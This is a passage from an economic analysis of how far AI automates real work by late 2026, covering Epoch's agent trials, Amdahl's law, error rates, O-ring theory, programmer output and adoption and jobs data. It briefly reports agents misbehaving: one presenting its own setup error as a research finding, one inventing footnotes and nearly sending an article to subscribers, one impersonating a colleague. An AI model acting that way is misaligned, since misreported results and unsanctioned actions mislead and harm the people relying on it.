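Next, Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 the data for an article he had already written, on how well people had predicted AI progress in 2025. The first draft had no graphs, omitted some of the survey questions and gave explanations without evidence. Ho responded with about 40 comments over two rounds. Claude added the graphs but put some labels in the wrong places, and the text remained stiff and inaccurate. Ho decided that rewriting the article from scratch would be easier than fixing it.

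The last task was the simplest for a person. Ho wanted an agent to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter service. This usually takes him about two hours. Claude's browser extension couldn't select the whole document and began reading it one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, copied the main text to Substack but left out some footnotes and invented the others. At one point, its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than 10,000 subscribers.

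Ho had given the agents access to the documents and websites, so they failed mostly because they lacked ability. Lack of context was also part of the problem with the article, as Ho thought Claude knew too little about how he likes to write, even after seeing a few earlier pieces. Ho spent at most an hour on each task, so a more patient or expert user might have got better results.

He gave even odds that AI would complete the website task by late 2027, the copying task by mid-2028 and the article task by late 2028 or early 2029. A task would count as complete only if he wanted to use the result.

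In October 2026, Epoch repeated the exercise on a larger scale, giving six models 11 tasks based on its staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), but Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it.

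The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgment. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. This error is serious because someone who read only the report could easily believe the finding.

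Hong and colleagues removed one task from the test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. This is a small case of deployed automation, but removing the task also makes the test harder to interpret. If Epoch drops tasks once AI can do them, the remaining tasks will always understate AI's usefulness.

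Newer models haven't passed the remaining tasks either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two models and four others, and none met the standard that Epoch, a small research organisation, sets for its employees. Fable 5.2 fell short even though it can complete about two in five of RLI's freelance projects.

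## Why automating most steps does not automate most output

Epoch partly automates its basic charts, but its researchers still do the rest of each report, so AI can save them at most the time they used to spend on charts. Similarly, in larger workflows, once AI handles most of the steps, the steps left to people largely determine how much more a company can produce.

### The arithmetic of a partly automated workflow

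Amdahl's law gives the gain from speeding up only part of a process. If a share f of the time goes to steps that become s times faster, the whole process becomes 1/((1−f) + f/s) times faster.

Suppose a workflow takes a person ten hours, and AI can do the steps that take up seven of those hours. If the AI works 20 times as fast as the person, it finishes those steps in 21 minutes. The other steps still take three hours, so the whole workflow is about 3.0 times as fast.

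| Share of time AI can reach | Speed of AI compared with a person | Hours for the workflow | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 times | 3.35 | 3.0 times |
| 70% | infinitely fast | 3.00 | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 20 times | 1.45 | 6.9 times |
| 90% | infinitely fast | 1.00 | 10 times |

In the first row's scenario, an infinitely fast AI would save another 21 minutes. The company could save as much by letting its existing AI take over 22 more minutes of the person's work. Giving the AI access to two more hours of work would more than double the gain.

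This compares access with speed, but a better model may also complete steps that the previous model couldn't, which would increase the share of the work AI can do. A model that only does the same steps faster adds little once those steps take minutes.

To estimate the delay, suppose the company opens another 5% of the workflow's time to AI each year as it finishes security reviews and connects old systems. To make the workflow ten times as fast, it needs to open about 95% with the AI in the first row, which takes five years, or 90% with an infinitely fast AI, which still takes four. The 5% is invented, but at any similar pace, the date when the workflow becomes ten times as fast depends mostly on how quickly access widens.

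The formula also leaves out checking and waiting. If the person spends an extra hour checking the AI's work, the gain in the first row falls from 3.0 to 2.3 times. A disputed invoice might need only an hour of the clerk's work but wait three days for the purchasing manager to answer and somebody to approve the payment. Automating the clerk's hour would barely change when the supplier gets paid.

None of this is especially reassuring for workers, because after a threefold gain, a company with no use for extra output could do the same work with a third of the human hours.

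### How errors add up, and what checking does

Suppose an AI agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and a workflow has 30 steps that all have to be right. If the errors are independent, the chance of a correct result is 0.98^30, or about 55%.

A model that is 99% accurate per step has a 74% chance of completing a 30-step workflow without error, and at 99.5% the chance is 86%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that small improvements in step accuracy can therefore greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. A model with 98% accuracy has an even chance of completing 34 steps in a row. At 99% this rises to 69 steps, and at 99.9% to nearly 700. This is a reason to expect automation earlier, because an improvement that looks trivial on a test of single steps can make a whole workflow practical.

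Checking each step reduces errors even without a better model. If a check catches nine out of ten errors and the agent repeats the step until it passes, the error rate per step falls from 2% to about 0.2%, and the chance of completing all 30 steps correctly rises from 55% to 94%.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this much further with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, they collected answers from separate runs of a model until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability pᵏ/(pᵏ + (1−p)ᵏ). For a model that is right 98% of the time, requiring a three-vote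 lead cuts the error rate from one in 50 to about one in 118,000. Their system made every move correctly, using relatively small models.

The method works when somebody has already divided the task into small steps and the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. The pump-seal invoice doesn't meet the second condition. The supplier gave the discount by phone, so it isn't in the paperwork. If 100 copies of a model read that paperwork, they will all vote to pay €6,000, because voting removes random errors but doesn't add missing information.

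Retrying can also do damage when a step changes something outside the agent's control. If the bank's confirmation gets lost, an agent that tries again may pay the supplier twice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites one test in which simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. In another, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% when each request carried a unique key that let the receiving system recognise a repeat. This is an ordinary engineering fix, but the bank or accounting program has to support it.

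Agents also have to notice when something is wrong. Wang and colleagues had a language model analyse 95 failed runs by six systems of cooperating agents. The original error typically came about 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the agents received evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases none of them acted on it. The paper also describes an agent in a simulated software company that needed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

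Since the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents recover. A simple model in the same paper suggests that recovery matters a lot. It assumes that each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and that each step taken with an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of ruining the task for good. An agent that never corrects its errors gets through 100 steps without ruining the task about 10% of the time. An agent with a 25% chance of correcting an error at each step does so about 60% of the time.

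The 55% is only an illustration, because errors aren't independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independence a useful starting assumption that hasn't been confirmed. It finds that long runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet predict which. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) argues that poor recovery from errors makes long runs fail more often than a constant error rate would imply. On the Remote Labor Index, however, projects that took people longer weren't harder for AI, perhaps because a long project can consist of many repetitive steps that an agent can check and redo.

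### Weak links in jobs and economies

The economist Michael Kremer used similar arithmetic in his 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this theory, a product's value depends on the quality of every task multiplied together. If a worker does four tasks perfectly and the fifth half as well, the product loses half its value, and if the fifth fails completely, the product is worthless.

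*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. Imas goes through the mathematics in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*. The quality of each task is proportional to the time the worker spends on it. A company can pay for a machine that does a task at a fixed quality, which gives the worker more time for the others.

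Say a worker has ten hours and five tasks. If the worker spends two hours on each, every task has a quality of 2, and output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. If AI takes over three tasks at the same quality, the worker can spend five hours on each of the other two, and output rises to 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 × 5 = 200. Output would rise even if the AI did its tasks only slightly more than half as well as the worker had.

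In this model, partial automation can raise wages because it makes the remaining human work more valuable. Automating one task also changes the return from automating others, so companies may automate several at once. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that estimates that add up the tasks AI can do overstate job losses when the tasks depend on one another.

The large gain in the example relies on quality rising in proportion to time, without limit. That is plausible for a lawyer's strategy, but spending two and a half times as long counting pump seals doesn't make the count two and a half times as good. Even when the model is right about productivity, jobs can disappear if customers don't want much more of the product at a lower price.

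O-ring production is a reason to expect a delay, but not necessarily a gradual transition. Imas gives the example of a company that would have to spend $10 million to automate a task. The company saves only some of the worker's time if 19 other tasks still need a person, but it saves the entire salary if this is the last task that does. One reader of the article concluded that white-collar workers could become more and more valuable and then abruptly stop being valuable.

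The same idea applies to whole economies. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but people aren't 100 million times as productive because somebody still has to decide what to compute. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links. Their main assumption is that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, which means that a lot more of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. Under that assumption, total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is unlimited.

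At an elasticity of 0.5 and with everything else unchanged, unlimited output of tasks that make up a share f of the economy multiplies total output by 1/(1−f). This is Amdahl's law with an infinitely fast AI. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so by this formula unlimited software would raise US output by only about 2%.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if US businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, about 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did. Historically, automating more tasks mattered far more than improving machines at a fixed set of tasks, as Amdahl's law would suggest. The estimate is rough because the economists used ChatGPT's research tool to work out which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

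If historical patterns continue, economic growth in the model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite, but not until about 2060, when machines have taken over the last weak links.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take these bottlenecks. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor objects that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The objection to Jones's dates is reasonable, since past automation may be a poor guide to a technology that could eventually do every mental task. But the bottlenecks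 remain in the meantime, and even the blogger's forecast is for 2040 rather than 2027.

### Redesigning the work around the AI

These calculations mostly assume that people's remaining steps stay the same, but a company can also rearrange or abolish them. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory where one operator ran a circuit-board dipping machine, soldered motor cables and inspected the finished motors, one after another. The stage took about 319 seconds, including 163 for soldering. When a robot took over the soldering, all three activities could happen at the same time. Even if the robot had been no faster than the operator, the stage could have finished a motor every 163 seconds, almost twice the old rate. Amdahl's law would predict no gain from a robot that works at human speed, because it assumes that the steps still follow one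 another.

Offices can do something similar by having people check the AI's work less often. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a workflow in which AI does several steps in a row and a person checks only the final result. If the result is wrong, the AI repeats the whole chain. Suppose there are three steps, the AI gets each right 95% of the time, and a check takes ten minutes. Including repeats, checking every step takes about 32 minutes on average, while checking only the final result takes about 12.

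For a less accurate AI, the long chain fails too often to be worthwhile. In this example, the long chain becomes the better choice when accuracy passes about 58% per step. A small improvement in a model can therefore have no effect on how a company works, or cause it to reorganise a whole department, depending on whether the improvement takes the model past such a threshold.

The advantage of a chain also depends on whether AI can do neighbouring steps. Demirer, Horton and colleagues compared the tasks in different occupations with data on how people use Anthropic's Claude. Where the tasks suited to AI were scattered through the workflow, people gave AI a smaller share of the work. This supports the theory, although the order of the tasks was a language model's guess.

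The pump manufacturer could redesign its purchasing so that the disputed invoice never arises. It could require every discount to appear in the order, ask suppliers to send invoices in a standard electronic form, and have software pay any invoice that matches its order. The AI would then not need the portal or the purchasing manager's memory. This option is a strong argument against the idea that companies must close every gap one by one.

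But the manufacturer would need its suppliers and staff to cooperate. Changes in one department may also cause trouble in others. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb find in *AI Adoption and Systemwide Change* that relying on AI makes decisions vary more, which is a problem when departments depend on each other's decisions. The Economic Innovation Group adds that someone has to decide who does the remaining work. If AI reads a hospital's scans, for instance, the hospital could give one doctor both patient consultations and oversight of the AI, or split them between two specialists. Redesign can produce much larger gains than filling gaps, but it is the slow stage in Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how technologies spread.

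### What happened to programmers' output

Programming is a good test of this arithmetic because access is seldom the problem.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes), within a year. The company met the target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

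By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. If AI had removed 90% of the human time that each one took, developers could have produced ten times as many. Under Amdahl's law, the doubling would correspond to AI removing about half of the time. The comparison is loose, partly because the typical pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, but it shows that output can rise much less than the share of work written by AI would suggest.

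To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use stayed the same. They cautiously estimate that AI raised output to 1.46 times its previous level. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, then kept growing as they used it more. The average gain from adoption was 44% in newer codebases and 12% in older ones, though the gain in older ones could be due to chance.

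Review became the bottleneck. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. It responded mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also approved changes without comment more often.

The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality, although reversals wouldn't reveal many problems that emerge more slowly. The company removed part of a human bottleneck within months, which is some evidence for the redesign argument. Other organisations may be doing the same. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that the share of changes reviewed by people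 was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written changes than for other changes. But the gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

The company in He and colleagues' study had close to ideal conditions for AI, with no limits on use and managers who wanted results. The exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools. Pull request counts also don't measure whether customers got twice as much useful software.

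Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) come closer to measuring that in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, which avoided comparing adopters with people who might be using AI privately.

Developers who had adopted every kind of AI tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases (finished versions for users). The economists estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output at one stage and human effort at the next, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. Extra code is therefore worth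 little unless people also have more time to review and release it.

In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but people's total use of newly launched apps in their first three months did not. Either many of the additional apps weren't very good or users hadn't found them yet, and the data don't show which. Faster AI coding wouldn't solve either problem.

The 30% could understate the gain if each release now contains more improvements, and the study has little information about quality. It also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, which may be where AI helps most. But software is the field where AI has the best access and the most enthusiastic users, and by early 2026 a very large increase in activity there had led to a modest increase in finished products. The tools have improved since then, and if other companies let AI review and release code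 as well as write it, the next measured gain could be much larger.

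## What adoption and employment data show by late 2026

Outside software development, AI has changed working life much less. About a quarter of American businesses now use it for anything, and most of them seem to use it for a few tasks that people start and check.

### How many businesses use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Between 21 September and 4 October 2026, 24.6% said they had, up from 17.3% in early November 2025, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the official data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

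Earlier figures aren't comparable because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025. Until then, it asked only about AI in producing goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) recounts that the share on that question rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. When the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, the measured share jumped to about 18%, mostly because of the new wording.

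The survey also counts a bakery with five employees and a national bank as one business each. Willison (2026) shows in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that, averaged over six surveys, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but that these firms had 32% of all employees. If the ratio between those shares has held, firms using AI now employ about 44% of workers, though many of those workers may never use it themselves.

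Businesses have predicted their own AI use fairly well. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the actual rate at the end of June was in line with this (Federal Reserve, 2026). In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI six months later, slightly fewer than actually did. If the share keeps growing at the past year's pace, half of American businesses will use AI by late 2029. Growth could speed up, but this projection counts any use of AI, which is a very low bar.

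Other sources give much higher numbers. Ramp, which sells company cards and expense software, counts a customer as an adopter if it paid for an AI product that month. Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that 56.8% of businesses had adopted AI in October 2026 by this measure. In March, Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) compared its own estimate of 50.4% with the government's 18.9%.

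The two numbers can both be right. Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026* that Ramp's data cover only its own customers, leave out free tools and don't show whether anybody uses a subscription. He also cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. But 36% of the respondents worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, so the sample doesn't represent ordinary businesses.

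Eurostat found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms used it, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. An executive can probably answer yes if anyone in the firm uses AI, whereas the US Census Bureau asks about use in a particular two-week period.

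### How much work they hand over

In the winter survey, 57% of businesses that used AI had it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Sourcing, which covers the pump-seal invoice, was among the functions least likely to use AI, along with production and distribution. Workers who used generative AI mainly used it to write or edit text, look things up and analyse documents.

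In the same survey, 66% of the firms using AI said that it only helped people with their tasks, so at most 34% had used it to replace any. Bonney and colleagues add that 71% of the firms that had replaced tasks had replaced only a small number. That leaves at most about 10% of AI-using firms, or under 2% of all American firms, that had used AI to replace more than a few tasks. Those firms may be larger than average, and the survey is almost a year old, so the share of work involved could be higher now. Only about one business in ten responded, which makes small percentages like these less certain.

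Individual workers have taken up AI faster than businesses have. About 41% of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). But they may use it for only a small part of the week. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week, though executives may not be typical of their staff.

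Hours of use don't count the work an agent does unattended. Spending is a better guide to that work, and it is extremely uneven. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the money that Ramp's customers pay to OpenAI and Anthropic. The typical firm in that top 1% spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, or over $120,000 a year, which is as much as a good salary. The median firm spends $16.32 per employee per month, less than the usual price of one subscription. Heavy use of AI is therefore concentrated in a few companies, mostly venture-backed ones in technology, finance and technical services.

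Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Customer support's share grew from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, which may be an early sign of automation spreading beyond programming.

Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. He finds that Sunday's share of the text that businesses process with AI fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. Agents working around the clock would do about 14% of their work on Sundays.

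The conclusion is reasonable about who starts the work but weaker about who does it, because an agent can work for hours on one instruction. Even a fully autonomous invoice agent would have little to do on Sundays, when suppliers send few invoices. The weekly pattern does rule out large numbers of agents finding their own work all week, at least among Ramp's customers.

### Tasks AI could do and tasks people use it for

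*Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, compares what AI could do with what people use it for. It builds on the company's Economic Index of how people use Claude. To measure what AI could do, the economists used 2023 scores by Eloundou and colleagues, which count a task if a language model could at least halve the time it takes. To measure actual use, they looked for the same tasks in records of work-related use of Claude, counting a task fully if Claude carried it out by itself and as half if Claude assisted a person.

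In computing and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude's observed coverage was 33%. These occupations have adopted AI most readily, and most others had a larger gap relative to what AI could in theory do.

This comparison can both understate and overstate AI use. It misses people who use ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot or a company's own model, so it undercounts the tasks AI is helping with. Claude is also unusually popular with programmers, which may exaggerate programming's lead over other fields. A task can count as covered because enough people somewhere use Claude for it, even if most people in the occupation do it without AI, so observed coverage of 33% doesn't mean that AI does a third of the work.

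The theoretical scores are just as uncertain. Lund and colleagues point out that the 2023 scores assess GPT-4, which companies long ago stopped treating as advanced, against a list of American occupations. Such scores leave out tacit knowledge, relationships and the connections between tasks. When newer models repeat the scoring, their scores differ most for supervisors and for jobs that combine mental and physical work, the jobs that a list of tasks describes least well.

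Exposure scores also disagree with one another. Lund and colleagues describe research by Frank, Ahn and Moro in which individual scores were only weakly related and sometimes pointed in opposite directions. No single score predicted unemployment risk well, although five combined explained about 30% of the variation between occupations.

The scores also don't show whether automation helps workers or makes them easier to replace. AI might take over the routine parts of an accountant's job and leave the parts that need an expert, or take over the expert parts and leave work that many more people could do. In a study of job advertisements in 39 countries, which Lund and colleagues also summarise, Klein Teeselink and Carey found that only automation of the expert parts predicted job losses and stagnant wages.

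An exposure score is therefore a poor forecast of deployed automation.

### The missing white-collar jobs

The US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had stayed on its 2005–2019 path, according to a November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group (summarised in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall to employers hiring fewer people rather than to layoffs.

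The comparison depends heavily on the trend line, which assumes that white-collar work would have kept growing at its pre-pandemic rate for another seven years. More than half of the 1.5 million is growth that didn't happen. The researchers also list higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

The timing also makes AI an unlikely explanation for the start of the decline. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in the core white-collar industries peaked in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. No company could have reorganised around it by then. Output in these industries has kept growing since, as it would if AI were replacing workers, but also if companies had hired too many people during the pandemic and were now managing without them.

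In industries that use a lot of AI, the share of job advertisements that were for entry-level roles was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. Across the wider economy, that share barely changed. This is better evidence than the total, because interest rates alone wouldn't obviously push down the entry-level share in just those industries.

*You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, has a stronger design because it uses administrative records that link workers to employers and compares industry-state combinations that are more and less exposed to AI. In the most exposed fifth of these combinations, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release, after adjustment for other factors. Most of the fall came from reduced hiring.

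The paper describes the drop in hiring as immediate, but almost a year after ChatGPT's release, fewer than 4% of businesses reported using AI to produce goods or services. This makes it hard to attribute the drop simply to businesses adopting AI. Employers might have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work, or staff might have used it without telling anyone. But another shock to the same industries at the same time would produce the same pattern in these records.

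Remote work is one possible explanation for the slowdown in early-career hiring after the pandemic. In the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring*, the economist Yannick Schindler says that AI "wasn't the main culprit", though it may still matter. He and his co-authors think remote work may be reducing opportunities for junior staff, who need training and mentoring. The two explanations are hard to separate because AI can usually help with the jobs that people can do from home.

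Massenkoff and McCrory found a similar pattern with different data. The chance that people aged 22 to 25 would start a job in an exposed occupation in a given month fell by about half a percentage point, or 14%, after ChatGPT's release. The result was barely statistically significant, and they found no such effect for workers over 25. They also found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers.

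Some estimates of AI's effect are much larger. Dominski and Lee, cited by Lund and colleagues, found that each extra 10 points of exposure was associated with a 5.6 to 8.5 percentage point decline in employment. If AI had caused losses that large in every exposed occupation, they would be obvious in the national totals, but white-collar employment is down by about 2%.

Employers mostly report that AI has not changed their total employment. When the Census Bureau asked businesses in the winter of 2025–26 about the past six months, 95.7% said AI had made no difference to employment, 2.3% said it had increased it, and 2.0% said it had reduced it, as Tabarrok reports. The answers two years earlier were almost the same. These surveys could miss some of the slowdown in hiring, because a manager might not count a vacancy that was never advertised. But the answers would be hard to explain if AI were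 replacing workers on a large scale.

In *Does AI eliminate jobs?*, Kharazian (2026) reports that employment, including entry-level hiring, grew by 10% at firms that adopted AI, in a sample of more than 21,000 American firms. AI didn't necessarily create those jobs, because companies that are about to expand are more likely to buy new software. A firm can also grow by taking business from competitors, which then cut staff.

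### Call centres and freelancers

Call-centre work is done on a computer, follows scripts and leaves recordings that AI can learn from, so it should be among the first jobs that AI automates. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who leave find other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

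In the Philippines, however, contact centres and firms that do other outsourced office work added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to industry association figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026). The association has an interest in reporting growth. But both reports could be accurate, because companies in rich countries may be automating some calls and moving others to cheaper places.

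Revelio's evidence is about timing, so it can't establish that AI caused the decline. Ramp's figures are another reason for caution, because support departments accounted for almost none of its customers' AI spending as late as June 2026, well after the decline began. If those departments have now started to automate in earnest, most of the effect on employment is still to come.

Freelancers lose work faster than employees do because a client can stop placing orders. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) compared Upwork freelancers in the fields ChatGPT affected most, such as writing, with those in less affected fields, before and after its release. The affected freelancers got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less, and having one of the best records didn't protect them.

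This design gives better evidence of causation than the employment totals, because the comparison group faced the same economy and the same platform, and the change came soon after a known date. But the effect was small, the study covered models from 2022 and 2023, and freelance work is the easiest kind to hand over to AI. Today's models can complete a large share of some freelance projects, so the effect is probably bigger now.

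### What stops companies from using AI more

The integration view implies that companies want to automate more but can't give AI the access it needs. Surveys partly support this, but they also suggest several other reasons for limited automation.

*Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) found in early Census data that businesses not using AI most often said it wasn't applicable to them. That may be true for a roofing company, but for an accounting office it more likely means that nobody has shown the owner what AI can do. The finding dates from when models were much weaker, but three-quarters of American businesses still don't use AI.

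People who have tried AI tend to complain about cost and accuracy. *AI Tools Adoption across the Double Diamond Workflow* (2026) surveyed about 440 designers, including some who didn't use AI, on what held them back. About 35% named cost and 34% named accuracy or reliability. Smaller shares named incompatibility with their workflow and constraints imposed by their organisation, each a separate option. Designers can often use AI on their own files, so access probably matters less to them than to an accounts department.

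Data problems come up more where AI has to work with an organisation's own records. *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (2026) surveyed people who protect financial companies from cyberattacks. Of the respondents, 42.9% called data problems a major challenge and another 35.7% called them significant. One security officer said a model's results were unreliable because it was fed partial data from too many sources. A survey would record that shortage of context as a lack of accuracy. The percentages are weak evidence of how common the problem is, since they are consistent with a sample of as few as 14 people. The paper also names regulation and a shortage of expertise as barriers.

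Manufacturing experts describe much the same obstacles as Constantin. The *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (2026) lists the cost of connecting data across vendors and old systems, the fear that private designs will leak, and a lack of training. It adds that engineers often abandon AI tools that don't fit their existing reviews and certification steps. This is expert opinion, which can identify obstacles but doesn't measure how often each one stops a project.

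The most widely quoted figure on failed projects, that 95% of company AI pilots fail, comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT's NANDA project. The report drew on interviews with people at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at conferences, and a review of about 300 publicly announced AI projects. The sample was small and far from random, and NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, so it had some interest in showing that existing tools were inadequate.

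Among the organisations surveyed, 60% had considered buying or building a specialised AI tool, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into use with lasting benefits. About one in four of those that ran a pilot therefore succeeded, and most of the other 95% never ran one, so the 95% isn't really a failure rate for pilots either. About 40% reported deploying general tools like ChatGPT. The 95% figure is also more than a year old and shouldn't be used as evidence about 2027.

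The report attributed its statistic more to tools that didn't retain feedback or adapt to a company's way of working than to regulation or infrastructure. That is close to Patel's view that models lack continual learning. But a tool might also fail to adapt because nobody connected it to the company's records, and a manager who fills in a survey can't easily tell the difference.

Price seems a weak explanation for light use. The median Ramp customer spends less than $17 per employee per month on AI, and Kharazian finds that the average price of a given amount of AI use fell 21% in one month. Cost may matter more for long agent runs, which can still be expensive.

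A comparison of firms gives the best hint that integration matters. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms were more likely to report job cuts if they had built AI into more business functions and invested more in their operations to support it. Once the researchers accounted for both factors, employees' own use of AI for their tasks had no significant link to job cuts. It is unclear what caused what, since firms that already wanted to cut staff may have invested in AI for that purpose. But the pattern is what one would expect if giving employees a chatbot replaces few people, however capable it is, and connecting an agent to the company's systems replaces more.

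### How far this is from most work

The shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs, even if AI caused all of it, is about 4.5% of the white-collar jobs expected on the pre-pandemic trend. The core white-collar industries provide about a fifth of US employment, according to the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, so the shortfall is roughly 1% of all American jobs.

Companies can also use AI to do more with the same staff, which would not show up in job figures. For a generous estimate of this effect, suppose the 41% of workers who use generative AI each spend 1.5 hours a week on it, as executives do, and that each hour produces what would otherwise take four. AI would then do the equivalent of six hours' work a week for each user, or about 6% of all working hours. The fourfold gain is invented and probably too high for most office work, but the other two numbers are about a year old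 and have surely risen. If both had doubled, more than 80% of all workers, including those who drive, cook and build, would be using AI, and the result would be about 25%, still less than half.

Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the following three years. Their employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. Both groups answered before the strongest models of 2026 came out, and executives have no special knowledge of what AI will be able to do. But they decide how much of their companies' work to give it, and they were planning small changes.

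## What forecasters expect when ability and delay are combined

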